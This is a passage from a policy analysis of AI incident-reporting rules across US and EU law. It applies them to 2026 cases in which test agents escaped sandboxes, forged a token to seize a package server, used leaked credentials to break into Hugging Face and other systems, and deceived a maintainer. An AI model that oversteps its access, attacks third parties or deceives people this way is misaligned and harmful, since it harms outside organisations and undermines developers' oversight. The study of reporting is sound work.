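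If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been listed, Hugging Face would have had to decide whether the break-in was material. OpenAI would have had to decide the same about the takeover of its package server and the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July. The damage to Hugging Face would have mattered to OpenAI's investors mainly through lawsuits and lost business. Google's parent company and Meta are listed, but the known intrusions by their models affected other people's systems and are very unlikely to be material to companies of that size.

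The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a federal law of 2022, will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The duty begins when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Under the proposal, Hugging Face could well have counted as a covered information technology company. OpenAI might have had to report the loss of control over its own server, though Congress had outside attackers in mind when it wrote the law. The proposal would not have required OpenAI to report what its agents did to someone else.

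The EU's NIS2 directive has a lower threshold. It applies through national laws, which some member states were late to pass, and covers medium-sized and large providers of services such as cloud computing. They must report incidents that have a significant impact on their services. An incident counts if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage to others, even if it does little actual harm. Providers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

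Hugging Face has a large office in Paris and sells computing and storage, so NIS2 may well cover it. Under more detailed Commission rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if trade secrets are stolen or if suspected malicious access could severely disrupt operations. The copied code repositories and the administrator-level access could meet these criteria. The intrusion came from a test gone wrong, but that wouldn't matter, because on 13 July Hugging Face had every reason to suspect an attacker. OpenAI would have had no matching duty for the damage to Hugging Face, since the duty under NIS2 depends on the effect on the reporting company's own services.

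Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides how personal data are used must tell its data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organisation that stores the data for someone else must tell that customer without undue delay. Hugging Face could have had both roles, the first for its users' account details and the second for personal data in users' private datasets. OpenAI has the first role for the 53 images from ChatGPT users that its agents posted online. If the images identified people in the EU, OpenAI itself would probably have had to report the breach, which makes this one of the few cases where ordinary breach law places the duty to report on the developer.

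A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires the maker of the exploited software to report. Its reporting rules were due to apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. If the July events had happened after that date, JFrog might have had to report the flaw in its package server once OpenAI told it. But the law's definition of active exploitation refers to a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an agent trying to pass a test counts as one.

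Except for the Cyber Resilience Act, these rules depend mainly on the victim noticing the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected anything. Their reporting periods could hardly have started before Anthropic contacted them, and no general breach law clearly required Anthropic to do so.

### Federal proposals and channels between governments

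Before the White House's October statement that reporting was mandatory, federal proposals were mostly modest. Wei and Heim list bills from 2024 that would have created or explored voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also cite White House memoranda from the same year that required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents". The Trump administration replaced those memoranda in 2025. New York and Illinois can let developers comply with a future federal standard instead of the state's own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

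Governments can also pass reports to each other, but only once one of them has received a report. New York may send reports to other governmental bodies, and Illinois may send them to the federal government. Under NIS2, national authorities must inform other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency when a significant incident crosses borders.

The channel for AI incidents with China that the United States announced on 25 September has the same limit. It connects governments and places no duty on companies, so each side can share only what it has learned by other means. In July, Hugging Face called the FBI about the intrusion, so US officials could have learned of it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. China has had a reporting rule for generative AI since 2023, but Wei and Heim describe it as a duty to report "illegal content", which an agent that broke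 into a foreign company's servers might not produce.

The table compares the duties, with California's included for reference.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident, defined by four kinds of harm | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Arguably covered, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market |
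| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, with a category for cybersecurity breaches | Signatories, including OpenAI | As above | 5 days for a serious breach; 2, 10 or 15 days for other harms | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 or 2 in urgent cases | Not covered |
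| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Probably not covered; the state said it was below the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not in force; same doubts as California |
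| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as California | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not in force; same doubts as California |
| US securities rule | Material cybersecurity incident | Listed company whose own systems are affected | The public, through a filing | 4 business days from deciding it is material | Not covered; neither company was listed |
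| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident | Critical-infrastructure organisation | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No duty until the final rule takes effect; could then fall on Hugging Face |
| EU NIS2 directive | Significant impact on the organisation's services | Covered service provider | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Possibly covered, with the duty on Hugging Face |
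| GDPR | Breach of personal data | Organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Covered only if personal data were involved; duty mainly on Hugging Face |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited flaw in a product | Manufacturer | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for an early warning | Reporting duty had not begun; could otherwise have fallen on JFrog |

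## Where should the threshold for reporting be drawn?

Any unauthorised access to a third party's system is probably the best single trigger for a prompt report. It would have covered five of the eight events from 2026 compared below, while a rule limited to death, injury or catastrophe would have covered none. But it applies only once an agent is inside someone else's system, when it is too late to prevent the incident. Triggers based on sandbox escapes or deception would give earlier warnings but also produce many more reports of minor events. Developers could put most of those in periodic summaries.

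*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised governments to choose thresholds that fit a clearly stated goal and to revise them as the technology changes. Reporting rules for agents have at least two goals: to warn people whose systems an agent has entered, and to let officials learn whether developers can control their agents. Officials can learn something about control from a failed escape, even though there is no victim to warn.

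Public incident databases do not offer a ready-made threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", while AIAAC, another public collection, covers only an event that "becomes public". That limit suits a database compiled from news stories, but it would defeat the purpose of a legal duty to report, which is to bring out events the public has not heard about.

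### Five possible triggers

A legislature could require a report after any of the following:

- Death, injury or catastrophic harm. Reports would be rare, and nobody would dispute that they mattered. Most of California's current categories work this way.
- Conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI proposed this in August 2026. It requires no injury and applies to models that are still in training.
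- Any unauthorised access to a third party's system. The owner never agreed to take part and may need to change passwords or look for damage, however little the agent did.
- Any escape from the sandbox, whoever it affects. An escape proves that the containment failed, and the next agent through the same gap may do something worse.
- Deception of the developer or tampering with records, whatever the outcome. Developers rely on transcripts and monitoring to notice everything else, so an agent that falsifies them can hide events that would meet the other triggers.

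Only the harm trigger depends entirely on an outcome. The others depend on what the agent did, which a developer with good monitoring can see sooner.

In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI first asked the state to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". The company defined these as anything a model does that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information. On 9 September, it turned the idea into a proposed duty to notify people. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that companies should promptly tell affected parties in writing when a model circumvents another organisation's security controls and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

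### The triggers applied to eight events

The table uses OpenAI's August wording. "No" means that nothing in the public evidence meets the condition.

| Event (2026) | Death, injury or catastrophe | OpenAI's proposal | Unauthorised access | Sandbox escape | Deception or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May: failed attempt to reach the internet | No | No | No | Only if attempts count | No |
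| 26 May: use of exposed Hugging Face tokens | No | Arguable | Yes | Probably | No |
| 18 June: access to the Medicare portal | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| 26 June to 5 July: takeover of OpenAI's package server | No | No | No | Probably | Arguable |
| 9 to 13 July: use of the Organization 1 account | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| From 9 July: takeover of the Modal customer's container | No | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | No |
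| 11 to 13 July: Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 25 to 28 July: pressure on an open-source maintainer in the UK tests | No | Arguable | No | No | No |

Several of these answers depend on definitions that a statute would have to supply. The package server was outside each agent's own container but inside OpenAI's research environment, so taking it over was an escape only if the sandbox ends at the container. According to OpenAI, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, and OpenAI's network controls at first stopped the second one from reaching the internet. Both agents had already escaped if the boundary is the container, but if it is the company's network, the second escaped only when it got past those controls through the package server.

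The takeover is also a hard case for the deception trigger. The agents gave the server a forged access token, which it accepted despite the invalid signature. This fooled software, but there is no sign that the agents were trying to hide the takeover from OpenAI's staff. A rule on deception should specify whether it covers forged credentials, because otherwise it might be read to cover almost any hacking.

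Modal told Fortune (2026) that the customer whose container the agent took over had published an access point "that allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution". OpenAI reports that the agent still had to exploit the application to gain full control of the container, and the customer had presumably not invited anyone to do that or to attack another company from there. The access was therefore probably unauthorised, but a developer could reasonably argue that OpenAI's wording did not require a report, because the open access point had no security control to bypass.

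At Organization 1, agents logged in to an account with a password that had already leaked. The associated repository was public, so the account's owner may have had no confidential information there. The agents stored credentials in the account, but these belonged to another victim, Hugging Face.

### Does OpenAI's trigger need both conditions?

On an ordinary reading, the August wording requires both conditions because it joins them with "and", so conduct that could get past security controls without putting confidential information at risk would not qualify. Meta's Muse Spark model changed another company's internal systems in a test, and nobody has said that it read anything confidential. If it could not have done so, the August wording would exclude the incident, even though that company would want to know about it.

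Lehane's September version partly fixes this, because altering a protected system is reportable even if the agent reads nothing confidential. But it drops the word "could", so it would not cover the UK case, in which the maintainer refused the agent's malicious code and no one's systems or information were harmed. The August wording might cover that case, since the code could have compromised the project's users if the maintainer had accepted it. The September version also adds "materially", which a company could use to avoid reporting small intrusions.

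Both versions require the agent to get past security controls, and this condition may cause more trouble than the one about confidential information. In many of the 2026 cases, agents logged in with passwords or tokens that someone had left exposed. A developer could argue that the agent bypassed no controls because the login system accepted a valid password, but the password's owner should still be told. Any version of the rule, including one based on unauthorised access, should state that using someone else's credentials without permission counts.

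Experience with data-breach laws suggests companies would use such a gap, as they used the exemption for encrypted data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed that loophole, according to the study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

Replacing "and" with "or" would make OpenAI's trigger cover nearly as much as one based on unauthorised access. The September version would still apply only to development and evaluation, so it would not cover a released product that acts against a third party. Notice would also still go to the affected party, not to an authority. Lehane says OpenAI supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" and is still working out which ones to include.

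OpenAI plans to escalate a much wider range of incidents internally than it proposes companies should have to report by law. Its technical report describes a planned internal system for grading and escalating misbehaviour. The triggers include "attempted boundary circumvention" and unauthorised coordination between agents, as well as getting round third parties' security controls. The failed attempt of 8 May and the message board would both have qualified. Some difference is reasonable, because an internal alert takes less work than a report to the government and carries no legal risk. But the internal triggers show that OpenAI regards these smaller events as useful warnings.

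### What the critics suspect

OpenAI's request drew suspicion partly because of the company's record on AI laws. It had opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also published the request late, on 21 August, in the final days of the legislative session and 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of agent hacks.

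One criticism is that the proposal would burden OpenAI's rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that monitoring during development would cost smaller developers money and staff and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI (2025) had used a similar argument against state regulation in an August 2025 letter, which asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear".

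This criticism has some merit against compulsory monitoring, but less against reporting. Brookings estimated that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five are well funded. Smaller companies that train a large enough model must also report, but a short notice costs far less than a monitoring system, and a company only has to write one if its agents have broken into a system. Kimura also accepted that such protections may be necessary, whatever advantage OpenAI gains from them.

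Others suspected a publicity exercise. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked the company's claim to have supported SB 53, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

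Calvin's point is the best argument for the proposal, which would cover models in training and would not require that anyone be hurt first. The August wording is also clearer than OpenAI's earlier policy plan, because a developer can at least tell from it what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the earlier plan for leaving "critical safety incident" undefined, and compared this with the federal cyber reporting law of 2022, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

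However, the proposal clearly covers only one of the eight events in the table, the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had already made public. The company may be sincere, but its proposal would have required it to disclose little beyond what it disclosed anyway.

### What the other triggers miss and sweep in

The harm trigger covers none of the eight events, and hospitals or the news would alert the authorities to almost everything it does cover.

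Unauthorised access is a much better test, but it misses the takeover of the package server, because OpenAI owned that server. It could also cover trivial events. Many websites forbid automated visitors in their terms of use, so an agent that reads such a site while comparing hotel prices is arguably accessing it without authorisation. Legislators could exclude such visits by limiting the test to accounts, private data and computing resources that the owner has not opened to the public. They would also need to include machines left open by mistake, or the rule would not cover the Modal customer's container.

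A sandbox trigger that covers only escapes would miss agents that act outside the limits of their task through an existing connection. In the tests that involved Irregular, agents reached the internet through a connection someone had left open and entered the systems of up to eight organisations. The UK institute's agents did not need to escape either, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

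The sandbox trigger would also cover events that look harmless. When OpenAI's agents got out on 8 July, the first thing they reached was a public page listing software bugs. A report of this would have been the best available warning of an intrusion that began three days later. But officials would probably receive many similar reports that were not followed by an intrusion.

Deception is the hardest trigger to define. Agents often claim to have finished work that they have not done, and a broad rule would make each false claim reportable. But a narrow rule might miss serious misconduct. The agents that entered Hugging Face did most of the damage with stolen credentials and software flaws, and the intrusion would have mattered just as much if they had hidden nothing from OpenAI. The rule would also have to specify who must be deceived. The agent in the UK tests invented several people to pressure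 a volunteer, which deceived a member of the public rather than the agent's developer.

None of the five triggers clearly covers that UK case. The agent used public channels, the internet connection was allowed, and the maintainer stopped the code. Yet few of the eight events show a clearer intention to get at a stranger's software. A rule based on access therefore also needs a clause for serious attempts against a third party. The clause would have to define "serious", perhaps to include sending working malicious code to someone outside the test but exclude trying an expired password once.

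### Would low thresholds flood the authority?

A low threshold can make important reports hard to find among unimportant ones. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems stop being useful when they receive more reports than anyone can sort, especially if most are complaints about a product.

The closest thing to an estimate of the number of incidents comes from METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 incidents, collected for that report and since, in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

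A small office could read the 44 reports on METR's list in a week, but the list is only a selection. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's documents about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, which may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

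The number of reportable incidents depends on how deception is defined. In 25 of the 44 incidents on the list, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. It did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any incident. A broad deception trigger might have produced at least 25 reports, while one limited to successful tampering with logs or monitoring would have produced none.

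A threshold of unauthorised access would probably produce a manageable number of reports. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 reports, even if the developer reported each run separately. This is a rough estimate, because the review missed a case and the rate depends on how many tests have a faulty connection. OpenAI's search of its records led it to notify more than 100 organisations. A separate report for each would have kept officials busy but not overwhelmed them.

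Escapes and deception could produce far more reports. Researchers are reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, though some come from tests designed to provoke it. There is precedent for that volume. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people who work in aviation, received over two million reports between 1975 and 2023, according to Wei and Heim, an average of more than 40,000 a year. The aviation system had decades to develop its staff and methods, whereas an AI authority would start from nothing. But it would deal with only a handful of large companies, and each could sort and combine its own reports before sending them.

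The number of reportable incidents would depend heavily on how the authority counts them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposed catalogue of agent failures, gives a whole campaign one record, however many files or victims it involves, and merges multiple accounts of the same event. By this method, the 15,000 edits to the German wiki would be one record. The registry also separates events in which an agent acted from those in which an AI system was the target, a person acted on its output, or testers deliberately provoked the behaviour. An authority could use the same categories to exclude provoked behaviour, which METR also leaves out. But small victims could be overlooked in a large record. If OpenAI had filed a single report on the July campaign, that report should still have listed Organization 1's user and the Modal customer.

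### How other industries handle near misses

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at seven features of each system:

- whether its goal is learning or accountability;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it deals with safety, security or rights;
- how far a risk must develop before it becomes reportable;
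- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether reporters can be anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

Most compulsory reporting rules, including those for airlines and hospitals, start at serious harm. Reporting near misses is usually voluntary, although Wei and Heim say it could also be compulsory. Some systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace also accept reports of hazards before anything has gone wrong. Applied to the Hugging Face case, this would let a developer report a badly protected package server before any agent had used it.

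Near misses are a good reason to set the reporting threshold below actual harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1, and evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harm. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to agents. But the May and June events at OpenAI fit the pattern of near misses preceding harm, since agents used exposed tokens and the package server's flaws well before other agents combined the same methods in July.

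Aviation encourages people to report near misses by making it less risky to report them. The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the rail regulator copied this arrangement, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

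Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and AI companies have almost no unions, which help run some of the other aviation schemes. If rail is the better comparison, a voluntary scheme for near misses might attract only the developers that are already open. That is a reason to make at least some near-miss reporting compulsory, while protecting developers from penalties for what they report. Developers that fail to make a required report should still face penalties, because otherwise they could ignore the requirement without consequence.

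### Tiered reports and periodic summaries

The choice between a high and a low threshold becomes easier if different events require different kinds of report. METR has suggested something similar for investigations. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the organisation calls on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A reporting rule could divide events as follows:

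| What happened | What the developer sends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; unauthorised access to a third party's system; a serious attempt against a third party | A prompt report to the authority and a notice to the third party | Hugging Face, Organization 1, the Modal customer, Medicare, the exposed tokens, the UK maintainer |
| An agent reaches the internet against the rules, takes control of equipment outside its container, or hides its activity from monitoring | A short notice to the authority | The takeover of the package server |
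| Failed attempts and minor deception | Totals and a few typical examples in a periodic summary | The attempt of 8 May |

The middle tier would have mattered most in July. OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over the package server. A short notice would have given an official a reason to ask whether the tests should resume, though it would not have stopped them. The summary would be less urgent. An official can learn very little from one report of a failed escape, but a sudden rise in failed escapes after a developer starts training a new model would justify a telephone call.

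METR's severity scale could help developers decide whether an event belongs in the summary or in an individual notice. Its four levels are based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. They run from behaviour within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Individual notices could start at the level where an agent subverts routine security or monitoring. An advantage of this threshold is that it doesn't depend on how much damage the agent happened to do.

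The scale would need some work before it could be used in law. METR used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to score incidents within each level, and nearly half of the incidents came from Anthropic's documents. This is acceptable for research, but a regulator should not let a developer's model score that developer's incidents unless a person checks the scores.

Summaries also can't be more reliable than the logs they are based on. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, argue that a report about an agent should describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident, including its use of tools and memory. They mainly discuss attacks on agents, but suggest that the same description could be used when an agent causes the incident. They note that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if a problem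 builds up slowly. The 13 May activity on Hugging Face's site came to public attention about three and a half months later, so logs kept for only six months would have been available to investigators for less than three more months.

A tiered rule would also produce the information needed to correct it. If a year of summaries showed that failed escapes hardly ever led to anything more serious, the authority could ask for less detail about them. If they often came shortly before an intrusion, the authority could move them into the middle tier.

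## Who decides that an event is reportable, and when does the clock start?

A reporting threshold has no effect until somebody decides that an event has crossed it. In the 2026 cases the developer usually made that decision first, and at OpenAI it depended on several groups of staff, each answering a different question. The law then gives the developer a fixed time to report. California's clock starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word the law does not define. If discovery meant the first sighting in May, a 15-day deadline would have passed a month before agents entered Hugging Face. If it meant the day OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the deadline would have fallen two weeks after the public announcement.

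### Where an event can stop inside a company

A warning about an agent may pass through on-call engineers, a security team, researchers, lawyers and executives before it reaches an authority. Any of them might not pass it on, even if they are acting in good faith.

On-call engineers mainly decide whether to interrupt an activity. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not have to stop. OpenAI does not describe anyone raising the separate question that day of whether people outside the company should know.

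A security team looks for intruders and damaged equipment. OpenAI's responders found the takeover of the package server on 5 July and told JFrog about the flaw the next day. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already committed the company to telling software makers about vulnerabilities it finds, including those it comes across while using their products. Staff therefore knew what to do about a flaw in someone else's software, but they may have had no instructions for an agent that had learned to exploit one. This may be why OpenAI told JFrog so quickly and told nobody else.

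Researchers are likely to treat misbehaviour as a finding to study and publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to a system card. That is a normal way to publish research, but system cards come out with new models, possibly months after the behaviour began. The unidentified team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May may also have treated what it saw as a research finding.

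Lawyers decide whether the facts match a legal definition. A guide for company lawyers on Mondaq recommends that the general counsel review every critical safety incident report before it goes to California. This is sensible because the company could be liable for a false statement, but it also gives a say in the decision to someone whose job is to limit the company's liability. *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, cites four people who said that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies this, and nobody has published evidence that settles it.

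Executives can only act on what they are told. OpenAI admitted that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection, which suggests that nobody had connected the events. It is unclear whether any one person knew about all of the May sighting, the 27 June alert and the server takeover. Each could have looked like a contained technical problem, but together they showed agents cooperating to get around their restrictions over six weeks.

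### OpenAI's plan to centralise its response

OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a separate plan for each category, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. A server taken over by the company's own agents falls under both plans, so the team responsible for each could reasonably have left part of the problem to the other.

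OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI safety plan. The protocol will specify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The most severe alerts will page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

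The 30-minute rule might well have changed what happened on 27 June, provided that a scan of the internal network would be serious enough to page someone under OpenAI's new severity scale. The alert was accurate, so responders could not have dismissed it as a false positive, and they would have had to pause the test even if they thought the behaviour was harmless.

The plan is less clear about who reports to an authority. Its list of decisions includes notices to affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention regulators. Under the governance framework, staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident, and only then analyse whether a law requires a report. The framework does not name who makes the final decision. If staff classify an event as a server fault on the first day, it might therefore never reach anyone who knows the reporting rules.

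### What developers have promised to report

Before 2026, the leading US developers had published almost nothing about who decides that an event is reportable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked in late 2025 for frameworks on reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Two of the five had made narrower promises to governments. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises concern what a model could do, so neither clearly covers a model of ordinary capability that has broken into a company's systems. Anthropic, Google,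 Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the institute found the details of how they used the agreement unclear.

A company without a public framework could still have an internal plan. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, on-call rotations and "close coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams". The events of May to July suggest that this coordination was weaker in practice. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a more specific answer, which the institute reported without verifying. Z.ai claimed to have a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours.

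OpenAI has since published a governance framework that commits it to reporting incidents to the appropriate authorities within legal deadlines. The framework also lists ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, including reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, adds a voluntary process for telling the public about incidents.

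Any employee can flag a case under OpenAI's September process, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leadership. The company says it will favour transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

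The deadlines do not cover the cases that matter most to outsiders. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that OpenAI set no timetable for larger investigations, its track for complex cases that may require notifying third parties. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face intrusion on this track. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before such an investigation ends but has not promised to.

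The deadlines could make a large difference for smaller cases. OpenAI published six reports along with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives OpenAI's discovery dates for several of them. In one case a model used an exposed key to an online service without permission, and in another it uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. OpenAI discovered both on 25 May and published them 114 days later. Twelve business days from discovery would have ended around 10 June.

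### What starts the clock

A law can count the reporting period from one of four moments:

- Occurrence, when the event happens. This date is the hardest for a company to manipulate, but the deadline can pass before anyone knows there is something to report. The file that OpenAI found on 25 May was one of two uploads that Fried and Sabin date to October and January, so more than 16 weeks had already gone by.
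- Discovery, when the developer finds out. California uses this. It is fairer to the developer, but gives a company that monitors its agents poorly more time than one that monitors them well.
- Awareness of a particular fact. The EU's Code of Practice counts from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. For Hugging Face that was 20 July, although OpenAI staff had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving.
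- Reasonable belief, when the developer knows enough to think that a reportable event has probably happened. New York and Illinois use this.

California's version leaves two questions open. The first is whose knowledge counts as discovery. On 26 May a team at OpenAI knew that agents were reaching the internet, but the company's leaders apparently did not. If the clock starts only when a senior person knows, poor internal communication delays the deadline. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the clock could start with a junior researcher who doesn't know what the law requires.

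The statute also leaves unclear what the developer has to discover. The phrase "discovering the critical safety incident", as reproduced by the online legal library Counsel Stack, could mean finding out what the agents did or concluding that what they did meets the legal definition. On the second reading, a developer could spend a month deciding whether its agents had used "deceptive techniques" and still have 15 days left to report. The guide on Mondaq lists "discover" among the undefined terms that trigger deadlines and advises companies to define it themselves, which means that each company may choose its own starting date.

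California could fix both problems by adopting the reasonable-belief wording and specifying whose knowledge counts. A workable rule would count the knowledge of anyone whose job involves running, monitoring or securing the agents. Companies would then have a reason to teach those people which events to report internally.

### The clock applied to OpenAI's four dates

The table counts 15 days and 72 hours from each date on which OpenAI staff learned something important. It assumes a rule that made the events of May to July reportable, which California's law probably did not. It also assumes that the company knew something as soon as any of its teams did.

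| Clock starts (2026) | 15 days end | Position at Hugging Face | 72 hours end | Position at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: forbidden internet access | 10 June | 31 days before the intrusion | 29 May | 43 days before |
| 27 June: alert about the hacking test | 12 July | Second day of the intrusion | 30 June | 11 days before |
| 5 July: takeover of the package server | 20 July | A week after Hugging Face had cut off access | 8 July | 3 days before |
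| 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 22 days after access ended | 23 July | 10 days after access ended |

If the clock had started on 26 May, either deadline would have left enough time to act. The two-week deadline might even have produced a better report, because a longer investigation could have found the Hugging Face tokens that other agents collected that day. A three-day report would probably have described agents using a package server to reach the internet, without giving officials a reason to call Hugging Face. It could still have led someone to ask OpenAI whether it had closed that route.

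The length of the deadline matters most if the clock starts on 27 June. A 15-day report could have arrived as late as 12 July, when agents already had administrator-level control in parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A 72-hour report would have arrived by 30 June, while agents were still using the compromised package server and before OpenAI had rebuilt it. An official could then have asked why the test was still running.

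A 72-hour clock starting on 5 July would have left very little time to act. OpenAI's responders opened their security incident at 19:50 UTC that day, so the report would have been due by the same time on 8 July. Agents had reached the internet again almost 20 hours before that deadline, and less than two and a half days after it they made one of Hugging Face's machines disclose its passwords. To prevent that, an official would have had to read the report at once and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests. A general warning to Hugging Face would have helped only if someone had guessed that the company was a likely target.

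By 20 July, a report under either deadline would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could still have helped other potential victims and officials.

Developers can always report before the deadline. California has proposed shortening its reporting period to 48 hours, which would help if the clock started with early warnings, but would have made almost no difference in this case if it started only when a company had identified the victim.

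### Who else could decide

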